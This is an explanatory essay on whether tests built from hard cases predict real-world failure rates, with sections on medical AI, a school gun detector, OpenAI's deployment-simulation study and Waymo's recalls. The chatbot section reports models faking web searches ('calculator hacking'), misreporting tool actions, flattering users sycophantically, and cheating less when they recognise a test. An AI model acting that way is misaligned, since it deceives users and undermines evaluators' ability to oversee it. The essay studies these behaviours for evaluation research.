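In 2019 Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues had tested the system's accuracy on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme, but they used only images of high enough quality to grade. The hardest of those images could show which eyes were difficult to diagnose, but not that the system would give no diagnosis for a fifth of photographs in field use.

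The 21% is a true rate because the researchers knew how many photographs the clinics had taken. But it applies only to those clinics in that period, and it measures rejected photographs, not wrong diagnoses.

### Hidden groups of patients

A test set can also contain cases that a model fails on without anyone noticing the failures. In 2020 Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors treat the condition by inserting a tube to drain air from the chest, and most of the X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung came from patients who already had a tube. A model could therefore score well by detecting the tube.

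The researchers measured performance as the chance that the model scores a random X-ray with the condition higher than a random one without it. That figure was 0.87 overall and 0.94 for patients with a tube, but 0.77 for untreated patients without one, who most need someone to spot the problem.

Here many benchmark items resembled the cases the system fails on in use, because the test set included X-rays of untreated patients, although the labels didn't distinguish them from the others. The single worst X-ray would have looked like an isolated mistake, and the pattern appeared only when a radiologist sorted the images into groups. Even then, the benchmark could not measure the failure rate in a hospital, which depends on how many of its patients have already been treated. In an emergency department, where few have, the overall result could be much worse than on the benchmark.

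### A false gun alarm in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, police with drawn guns confronted a student outside Kenwood High School in Maryland who had been holding a bag of crisps. Software from the company Omnilert, which searches the school system's camera footage for firearms, had flagged him. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline:

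- At 7:04 p.m. the software issued an alert.
- By 7:06 p.m. safety staff had reviewed the images and cancelled it.
- At 7:17 p.m. the principal reported the alert to a police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct.
- At 7:23 p.m. the first officer arrived.

The principal had not noticed that the alert was cancelled. Maryland's inspector general for education found that anyone who enlarged the picture on a phone could miss the cancellation message. The inspector general also found, as The Banner reported, that the software had reacted to the position, angle and movement of the student's hand as well as to the bag. Four students sued Omnilert, the county and others in November 2026. Matthews (2026) reports in *What is Omnilalert?* that their complaint alleges the software had put the probability of a gun at 90%.

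Neither the school system's statement nor these news reports identify any images used to test the software beforehand, so it is unclear whether anyone tested it on a similar image. A picture of a hand holding a shiny object near the hip could have tested the first step, but not whether a principal would notice a cancellation on a phone. Most of the harm came from what people did with the output, which is a separate link in the chain Reynolds describes between a model's answers and their consequences.

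One incident shows that a failure can happen, but not how often. Calculating the software's false alarm rate would require knowing how many harmless objects the cameras recorded. The inspector general's figures start with the alerts that reached the school system. Fewer than 1% of those received between November 2023 and November 2025 required staff to notify the police. Matthews points out that the rest were not all mistakes, because some involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

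Even a complete record of alerts would not show how often the software misses a gun, because a missed gun produces no alert. A student wounded in a fatal shooting at a Nashville school in January 2025 has sued Omnilert, alleging that its system was running but did not detect the gunman's weapon before the first shots. No court has ruled on the claim.

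## Chatbots: difficult prompts and failure rates after release

A chatbot's bad answers stay in the company's logs even if nobody complains, unlike a gun detector's misses, which leave no record. The company can therefore grade a sample of real conversations and check whether its tests predicted how often the chatbot would give bad answers.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this for recent models behind ChatGPT in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They work for OpenAI, so the company was studying its own models. Outsiders cannot repeat the main analysis because the conversations it uses are private.

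### Replaying old conversations

Deployment simulation uses conversations with the current model to forecast how the next one will behave:

1. The researchers pick users' messages at random from recent conversations and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. They remove the old model's reply and everything after it, and the new model writes a reply instead.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
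4. A language model grades each reply for every known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that show it is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders check real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 with each of three earlier releases, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or praise for extremism, and nine concern misconduct, such as inventing search results.

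The sample is close to representative of real use, as the sampling argument requires, but it excludes business customers, programmers who connect to the models directly, and users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It also excludes conversations with attached files, such as a patient's blood test.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before they looked at the outcomes, but they had improved the simulation after the model's release, so these were not strictly pre-release forecasts.

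### The forecast from difficult prompts

The rival forecast came from Challenging Prompts, a set of tests that OpenAI already used when deciding whether to release a model. The prompts come from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, warns that error rates on these prompts "are not representative of average production traffic". The GPT-5.5 report repeats the warning.

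Like ImageNet-A, this set of prompts is a collection of real cases that earlier models got wrong. Williams and colleagues studied the prompts as a group and did not examine the hardest one.

They made two kinds of forecast from the prompts. If the new model failed more of the prompts in a category than the old model did, they predicted that the misbehaviour would become more common in use. To forecast the actual rate, they fitted a line for each category:

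log *q* = *α* log *x* + *β*

Here *x* is a model's failure rate on the difficult prompts and *q* is its failure rate in use. They estimated *α* and *β* from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then used GPT-5.4's *x* to forecast its *q*. Three models give very few points for fitting a line.

The table shows six of the nine categories that have difficult prompts. The last three columns give bad replies per 100,000.

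| Category | GPT-5.4's failures on difficult prompts | Actual rate in use | Forecast from simulation | Forecast from difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 36.5 | 47.6 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 11.5 | 12.1 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 92.1 | 53.9 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 25.1 | 18.6 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0% | 11.4 | 12.0 | 0.7 |
| Extremism | 0% | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 |

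GPT-5.4's failure rate on the difficult harassment prompts was about 330 times the rate of harassing replies in real use. OpenAI never suggested that the two rates would match, but the ranking of the categories also differed. GPT-5.4 did worst on harassment and second-worst on violence in the test, but its most common failure in real use was sexual content, which was eight times as common as violence. Like other filtered tests, the difficult prompts do not show how often people ask for each kind of content.

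GPT-5.4 also failed none of the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, such as fraud, but in real use it gave a bad reply of this kind about once in every 9,000 replies. The study counts bad replies without scoring how harmful each one was, so it cannot show whether the difficult prompts indicate how severe the worst failures are.

### Where the simulation did better

The simulation predicted the direction of large changes much better than the difficult prompts did. In 13 comparisons between one release and the next, a category's rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), while the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%), which is close to chance.

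Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were on extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the prompts predicted no change each time. The failure rate in use was 0.1 per 100,000 for GPT-5, then 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 for the later models. Rates this low depend on very few conversations, since 2.0 per 100,000 is about four in a sample of 200,000. But a test that every model passes can't show a change of any size. Both methods missed a rise in sexual content between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, from 53 to 89 per 100,000.

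The difficult prompts correctly predicted nine of the 14 smaller changes, and the simulation correctly predicted eight. The simulation's advantage therefore comes entirely from the large changes, which matter most to a company deciding whether to release a model.

The simulation's estimates of GPT-5.4's rates were more accurate than the forecasts from difficult prompts in six of nine categories. Its advantage was largest for non-violent wrongdoing, where the forecast from difficult prompts was 16 times too low. The difficult prompts gave more accurate forecasts in the other three categories, which were harassment, violence and self-harm.

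The overall difference in accuracy was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found and fixed an error in the forecasts from difficult prompts. The fix improved those forecasts and weakened the case for the simulation. Before the fix, p was 0.006. Williams and colleagues say the final result should not be described as confirming their hypothesis.

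OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and actual rates across all three forecast releases and 20 categories. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 7 or 15.

### Where the simulation did no better

A company could also use the old model's rates as its forecast for the new one. This takes almost no work, and the simulation did not beat it overall. The simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). An earlier version of the analysis had favoured the simulation because of a typing error in one of GPT-5.2's rates.

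Williams and colleagues explain that the simple forecast was hard to beat because many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The simulation was closer than the simple forecast in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. The explanation is reasonable, but a company doesn't know before release which rates will change, so it cannot use the simulation only for those.

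The accuracy of the forecasts varied widely by category. GPT-5.2 had misreported what its tools did in 65 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast that this rate would rise to 198 for GPT-5.4, and it rose to 207. But the simulation also forecast that the rate of made-up facts would fall from 268 to 127, and it rose to 322 instead.

#### An error by a factor of 21

The simulation's largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a better forecast.

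To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 reply again to messages from its own real conversations. This ruled out the choice of messages as a cause, so any remaining error had to come from the replay itself. They found that the replay caused most of the largest errors, probably because the software that ran it differed from the software behind ChatGPT. With a perfect replay, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

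A faithful replay is harder when a model works as an agent on long tasks with tools. The files and websites it used may have changed, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A judge model was given one real and one simulated session and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time at first. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitating model had access to the original session, the code and records of past tool responses.

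#### A rise that both kinds of test missed

For one category of failure, hard tests and replayed conversations both wrongly predicted an improvement. OpenAI tests for replies that encourage emotional dependence by having simulated users put pressure on the model over a long conversation. In the system card, the share of acceptable replies rose from 95.3% for GPT-5.2 to 98.5% for GPT-5.4. The replayed conversations also suggested a small improvement. But in real use, the rate of replies that encourage emotional dependence rose from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000.

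The simulated and real conversations may have been graded differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Timing could also matter, because the researchers measured GPT-5.4 only from one to three weeks after its release. In a typical category, rates varied more while a single model was in use than they changed from one model to the next. Some of that variation may come from changes OpenAI made to ChatGPT during that time.

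### Failures too rare for the replay

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million simulated conversations. OpenAI says that in practice the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

ChatGPT has enough users for much rarer failures to matter. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used it each week in spring 2025. If each of them had one conversation a week, a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would happen about 50 times a week.

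Williams and colleagues suggest that later versions could replay risky conversations more often and correct for their frequency. That would still miss failures that appear only when people use a new ability, because nobody could have asked the old model to use it.

The audit for unknown kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. Calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, was the only serious new kind the researchers knew of in these releases. They later ran the audit on a simulation of that release and concluded that the audit would have found the problem in advance. This is only one success, and the behaviour was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found nothing new. The researchers take this as evidence that no new kind occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies, assuming that the audit catches anything that appears at least ten times.

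OpenAI still uses difficult tests for rare, severe failures. Its overview *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) covers fixed tests, deliberate attempts to provoke misbehaviour, and deployment simulation.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. It might respond more carefully than it would to a user, making the test result too favourable, or misidentify the test's purpose and do worse than it would in real use. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that such awareness had already affected the results of some alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend.

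To measure how easy tests are to recognise, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own conversations and tasks and asked whether each was a test or real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from each type of traditional test, including SWE-bench and AIME, as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Most of the tests seemed to be recognisable from obvious clues, such as an exam-style question or an instruction to produce a file called `solution.py`. In many of the real conversations that it mistook for tests, people were trying out the chatbot or asking for help with schoolwork.

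The replayed conversations were almost indistinguishable from real ones by this measure, at 5.1%. According to OpenAI's statement on the method, tests drawn from real conversations generally avoid the recognition problem. If this holds for the Challenging Prompts, recognition cannot explain why they forecast so poorly. The way OpenAI selected them is a more likely cause.

A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning. In two groups of alignment tests, the model stated that it was being evaluated in 1.2% and 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about how someone might be checking or grading it in 62% and 76% of the tests, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

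#### Effects on behaviour

A test can make a model look worse than it is. Another OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), examined how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models showed acceptable behavior less often in the tests than in comparable real situations. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

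An agent's idea of what a test is for seems to affect its results more than knowing that it is being tested. In one experiment, telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its results, but describing the purpose of the test changed them substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions changed them in opposite directions.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on whether Anthropic's Claude models cheat less when told they are being tested. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line had little effect on Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one artificial task designed to tempt the model to cheat, and the author calls the work very tentative.

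Recognising a test can make a model look safer or less safe, so an evaluator can't correct for the effect just by knowing how often it happens. In its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43% of its audit records. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises the report for giving little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

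### Forecasts from public conversations

Researchers outside OpenAI cannot replay its private conversations, but they can use WildChat, the public collection that Schwarzer and Niekum used to test tail forecasts. The WildChat conversations date from 2023 and 2024, when people were using much older models. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies in 100,000 of them and compared the failure rates with those in ChatGPT.

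Forecasts from WildChat conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts also identified which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of comparisons, which is better than chance but not a strong basis for choosing between models.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) is a longer analysis that covered five OpenAI models and 19 categories. Ninety-five percent of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Replaying WildChat conversations with GPT-5.1 also produced calculator hacking at about the same rate as in real use, although the original conversations predate the behaviour by more than a year. Replaying old conversations can therefore reveal a new failure if the conditions that trigger it are ordinary enough.

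WildChat did worst on six categories related to agents, such as misreporting what a tool did or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. The size of the difference is uncertain, because this figure is hard to reconcile with their average error across all the misconduct categories, which was only a factor of 3.6. The weakness is easy to explain, since about two-thirds of the WildChat sample had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

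#### Ordinary failures and tests for severe ones

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. They used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. They could compare their ranking of 11 of the models with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour such as deception or resistance to oversight. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97.

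This could mean that models which misbehave less in everyday conversations are also safer in extreme ones. It could also mean that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect everyday faults, such as making things up or following instructions badly, even though its scenarios target more dangerous behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll do not know which explanation is right. If the second is, a good overall score on a test designed to provoke severe failures may be weak evidence that a model avoids those failures. The judge, an OpenAI model, might also have favoured other OpenAI models, although a second OpenAI judge gave almost the same ranking.

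### The GPT-4o sycophancy release

A company can also miss a common failure because none of its tests measure it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

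OpenAI suspects that several changes together caused this. One was a new training signal that rewarded replies that users gave a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer a chatbot that agrees with them.

OpenAI had tested the update in several ways:

- Its standard tests, including those of the model's behaviour, generally gave good results.
- In a trial with a small number of users, the people who tried the new version seemed to like it.
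- Some of the expert testers who talked to the model thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem.
- None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although some of its researchers were studying related behaviour.

OpenAI gave more weight to the good results than to the testers' doubts and released the update. By Sunday 27 April, it had seen enough of the model's behavior in use to change the model's system prompt. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

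The user trial was closer to real use than most benchmarks because it used conversations with real users. But it scored replies by whether people liked them, so a flattering reply could count as a success. Picking out the worst-scoring conversations would not have helped, since the most sycophantic ones could have been among the best rated.

A harder set of questions on mathematics or dangerous requests would not have revealed the problem either, because it was in how the model treated people asking for ordinary advice. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. Two categories in the later simulation study, emotional dependence and the reinforcement of delusional beliefs, cover some of the same behaviour.

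### Tests built from real incidents

A company can build difficult tests from failures it has seen in use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI did this after its staff used a model designed to work alone for long periods. The model misbehaved in ways that existing tests had not captured, so OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests. It found that when models improved on these tests, they also behaved more safely in use.

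This is some evidence that results on difficult items can carry over to real use, but OpenAI gives no figures for the improvement. It also introduced better monitoring and other training at about the same time, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from working on those tests. The company adds that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

The Challenging Prompts also come from real failures, yet they were poor predictors of failure rates. The two findings are compatible because developers can use a known failure to fix a model without knowing how often it occurs. If the medical chatbot once gave a user a dangerous painkiller dose, its makers could write 50 variations of that question and train the chatbot until it answered them all safely. Users would probably get fewer dangerous answers about painkillers, but the 50 safe answers would not show how often the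 chatbot still gave dangerous answers on other subjects.

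## Driverless cars: rare-scenario tests and the road record

Developers of driverless cars also turn unusual events from their own records into tests. Outsiders can check what happens after release more easily than they can with chatbots, because companies in the United States must report many crashes and all safety recalls to the government.

### Two benchmarks of rare scenarios

Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, released a benchmark of rare driving scenarios in 2025. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes its 4,021 recorded 20-second segments, which fall into 11 categories, such as construction zones, cyclists and debris. One segment shows a flock of birds and another a falling scooter.

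To estimate how rare such situations are, the researchers searched records of 6.4 million miles of driving. Software flagged 6,888 of those miles, or 0.1%, and human reviewers kept about 30% of them. The situations therefore make up roughly 0.03% of driving.

That share covers all the rare situations together, and it is not tiny. A person who drives 13,000 miles a year would drive about four of those miles in such situations. Americans drive about 90 million miles for every road death, so a failure could be thousands of times rarer than these situations and still matter.

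Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *nuReasoning*, made a larger benchmark from the records of Motional, another driverless-car company. They had an AI model rate the difficulty of more than 100,000 candidate clips from 1 to 10. Human experts checked the clips that scored 5 or more and confirmed 82% of them as rare scenarios. The final benchmark has 20,000 clips.

About 81% of the clips scored 5 or 6, and only 0.4%, or about 80 clips, scored 9 or 10, the top of the scale. The private test set has 1,000 clips with a similar mix, so it probably contains about four of the hardest kind.

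Huang and colleagues say that these levels describe a curated benchmark, "not the natural frequency of events in routine driving". A system's failure rate on the clips therefore doesn't measure how often it would fail on the road. The clips also come from only a few cities.

The selection rule may also exclude some of the most dangerous failures. An unusual event counted only if it made the recorded car change its behaviour, for example by braking or changing lanes. If a car drove past a "ramp closed" sign without slowing down, the AI model's instructions would lead it to give that clip a low score.

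Learning to handle rare scenarios does not guarantee good results in ordinary ones. Huang and colleagues trained a driving model on their clips and tested it on NAVSIM, a benchmark of mostly ordinary driving. It scored 72.7 out of 100, while a version trained on NAVSIM scored 82.0. Differences in sensors and scoring may explain part of the gap.

### How raters score the driving

Drivers can often respond to a situation in several acceptable ways, so WOD-E2E does not simply measure how closely a system copies the recorded car. Its scoring has four steps:

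1. Human raters find the moment when the car has to make a decision.
2. Software proposes up to 64 paths for the next five seconds. From a shortlist, the raters choose three different ones, including at least one that they consider appropriate.
3. The raters score each path from 0 to 10. They start at 10 and take off two points for each fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. They can deduct more if a path has several faults.
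4. The system under test proposes its own path, and a program compares it with the three rated paths at three and five seconds.

If the system's path is close enough to a rated one, it gets the same score. At speeds above about 25 miles per hour, "close enough" at three seconds means within 1 metre to the side and 4 metres ahead or behind. Outside those limits, the score falls quickly:

score = *s* × 0.1^(*r* − 1)

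Here *s* is the raters' score, and *r* is the error divided by the allowed error, in whichever direction that ratio is larger. A path 1.2 metres to the side of one rated 10 has an *r* of 1.2 and scores 6.3. The program uses the rated path that gives the best result, averages the scores for three and five seconds, and raises any result below 4 to 4.

Because the minimum score is 4, the benchmark doesn't show how bad the worst failures are. In one example, a system got a 4 for turning right when all three rated paths turned left. A system that drove into a crowd would also get a 4. A search for the benchmark's hardest item could find hundreds of segments tied for the lowest score.

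The average score also doesn't show how badly a system did on its worst segments. The best research system that Xu and colleagues describe averaged 7.99. It could have scored about 8 on every segment, or 10 on two-thirds of them and 4 on the rest.

The nuReasoning score is stricter about collisions. A system gets zero for a clip if its path leaves the drivable area or causes a collision with a moving road user. But touching a kerb and hitting a pedestrian can both score zero, so this score doesn't show how severe a failure is either.

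### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Both benchmarks are open-loop tests, in which a system proposes a path but never drives it. Other vehicles move as they did in the recording, whatever the system proposes. In a closed-loop test, a simulator carries out each decision, other road users can react, and the system has to deal with the results.

If a car drifts slightly towards a line of cones, it may lose a few points in a five-second open-loop clip. In a closed-loop test, it could end up behind the cones and have to find a way out. Xu and colleagues chose open-loop testing because simulating realistic camera images would have cost too much.

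*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for eight driving systems on NAVSIM, which is open-loop, and Bench2Drive, which has 220 simulated closed-loop routes. The table shows how closely each NAVSIM measure matched the ranking by Bench2Drive's overall driving score.

| NAVSIM measure | Rank correlation with Bench2Drive driving score |
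|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.90 |
| Progress along the route | 0.83 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.71 |
| Time to collision | 0.59 |
| Avoiding collisions it would have caused | 0.45 |

The overall scores on NAVSIM and Bench2Drive ranked the systems in much the same order, but NAVSIM's collision score only weakly predicted overall driving on Bench2Drive (correlation 0.45). One reason is that all eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100 on collisions, which leaves little to rank them by. With only eight systems, the true correlation could be anywhere from weakly negative to strongly positive. Because the comparison is with overall driving, it also doesn't show whether systems that collide more in one test collide more in the other.

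A system called SafeDrive had the best collision score on NAVSIM but ranked fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues think it drove too cautiously and lost points for being slow. But for this comparison they used a version of the Bench2Drive rules that reports slow driving separately and allows more time for each route, so this explanation is uncertain.

The closed-loop score doesn't directly measure danger. Under one version of the rules, hitting a pedestrian multiplies a route's score by 0.50, and each penalty for slow driving multiplies it by 0.70. Two slow-driving penalties therefore multiply the score by 0.49, which lowers it slightly more than hitting a pedestrian does.

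NAVSIM tests driving systems on recordings and Bench2Drive tests them in a simulator, so even a perfect correlation between their scores would not show that either benchmark predicts crashes on real roads.

### How many miles a road test needs

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, driverless cars would need to drive about 275 million miles (3 / 0.0000000109) without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

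Measuring the death rate of driverless cars would take many more miles than setting an upper limit on it. To estimate the rate to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the death rate of human drivers. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so researchers can measure the injury rate with far fewer miles.

Henry Liu and Shuo Feng, who work on the rare-event simulations described earlier, call this problem the "curse of rarity". If an event is ten times rarer, researchers need ten times as many miles to measure it equally well. Engineers who train a car on recorded driving face the same problem. Almost all of the recordings contain no dangerous event, so adding millions of miles of uneventful driving helps little.

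Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes that the cars' death rate stays the same. A software update can change it, so miles driven with an old version are weaker evidence about a new one. The rate can also differ between types of road, so 275 million miles on quiet streets would not show how safe the cars are on freeways.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars have now driven far enough for common kinds of harm to be measured. According to Fortune's article *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026), the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

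Waymo did this analysis itself. In 2025, company researchers including Kristofer Kusano and John Scanlon published an earlier version covering 56.7 million miles. They calculated the rate per mile of crashes that Waymo had reported to the government, regardless of who was at fault. They compared this rate with police crash records for human drivers in the same areas, adjusting the human figure for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

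The comparison's accuracy depends on how well it matches the two groups and adjusts for unreported crashes. But it measures harm on real roads, which no benchmark in this field does. The 2025 version covered ordinary streets but not freeways, so it could not show how the cars behave at a freeway closure.

By June 2026, the cars had driven almost as far as Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but not without a death. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but the death rate for human drivers also includes such cases. The record is therefore much stronger evidence about injuries than about deaths.

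### Recalls over closed freeway lanes

Waymo also issued two recalls in 2026 because its cars kept driving into closed freeway lanes. Waymo owns the cars, so a recall usually means that it updates their software or restricts where they drive.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US regulator for vehicle safety, covers the events up to June:

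- On 11 and 19 April, in six incidents, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars dealt with closures.
- On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again.
- On 8 June, it decided to recall 3,871 cars.
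- Between 16 and 29 June, it updated their software. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June.

The update helped the cars recognise construction zones, give them more priority over other hazards, and slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also improved its warnings about planned closures and made it easier for staff to help a car remotely.

Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the next recall documents list eight further closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that Waymo had changed its software again on 6 November to reduce how often the cars met closed lanes.

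On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles cited the three cars that had entered a construction closure on Highway 101 and another that had tried to pass police vehicles during a traffic break, as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide.

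Waymo filed the second closed-lane recall, covering 4,488 cars, on 19 November. It said it was still working on a remedy and that these closed-lane incidents had caused no reported collisions or injuries, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

Waymo filed another recall the same day, over how its cars respond to people directing traffic at intersections. In the incident that prompted it, a car followed an officer's directions, then something briefly blocked the officer from view and a collision occurred. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November.

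Calculating a failure rate from these incident counts would also require knowing how many closures the cars passed correctly, or at least how many freeway miles they drove. Without that, the counts show that the June update did not solve the problem, but not whether it reduced the risk at each closure.

### Covering a category and covering its cases

The situations that led to Waymo's recent recalls closely resemble those in the two benchmarks. The table includes two earlier recalls, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

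| Recall | What happened | Similar material in the benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Cars that had stopped for a school bus drove on while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out | School-bus rules, as a factor in nuReasoning's labels |
| May 2026 | An empty car came to an impassable flooded stretch of a 40-mph road | Flooded roads, in both |
| June 2026 | Cars drove into freeway construction zones | Construction zones, in both |
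| November 2026 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes | Road or lane closures, in both |
| November 2026 | A car responded wrongly after something hid the officer directing it | People directing traffic, in both |

The comparison shows only that experts had already identified these kinds of situation as ones to test. Waymo's researchers listed construction zones as a category in 2025, the year before the incidents in Phoenix and the Bay Area. The comparison does not show that Waymo's cars passed these benchmarks and then failed on the road, because the published results are for research models and neither benchmark's paper gives a score for the software in Waymo's taxis.

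A benchmark can cover a category, such as construction zones, without including every variation that could make a car behave differently. In Phoenix, cars failed to recognise signs at closed ramps. In the Bay Area, they drove between cones, partly because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. A test set could include thousands of construction zones and still lack one where avoiding another hazard leads a car through the cones.

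The number of possible variations grows quickly with the number of features. Suppose a construction zone has ten features that matter, such as the spacing of the cones, the lighting and the position of the nearest lorry, and each has three possible settings. That gives 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. Even 5,000 clips, each showing a different combination, would cover less than 9% of the total. Koopman's scenes with stop signs illustrate the same problem with fewer features.

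A car doesn't need to encounter every combination of features if it has learned a general rule, such as never crossing a line of cones. But one very hard construction zone can't show that the car has learned the rule, because a test has to vary the features to show that.

Work zones make up a large share of nuReasoning, and Huang and colleagues found some evidence that this helps. When they limited work zones to 20% of the training clips, their best model's score fell from 73.1 to 68.1. But the limit also reduced the total amount of training data, so they could not tell how much of the drop came from having fewer work zones.

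### One flaw in thousands of cars

If a driverless car misreads a closure sign, the next car will probably make the same mistake because it has the same software, whereas a taxi driver may well read the sign correctly even if the driver ahead misread it.

When all the cars in a fleet fail under the same condition, the average number of failures need not change, but the worst day is much worse. Suppose each of 4,000 cars has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day, so the fleet averages four failures a day. If the failures are independent, a day with more than 15 will happen about once in 560 years. But if every car fails under the same condition, and that condition arises on one day in 1,000, the fleet will still average four failures a day, with 4,000 on that day and none on the others.

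Real failures fall somewhere between these extremes, since the cars are in different places. Waymo's closed-lane incidents came in clusters. Of the 24 described above, 15 happened on 19 April, 18 May or 9 November. The three on 9 November involved the same closure on Highway 101.

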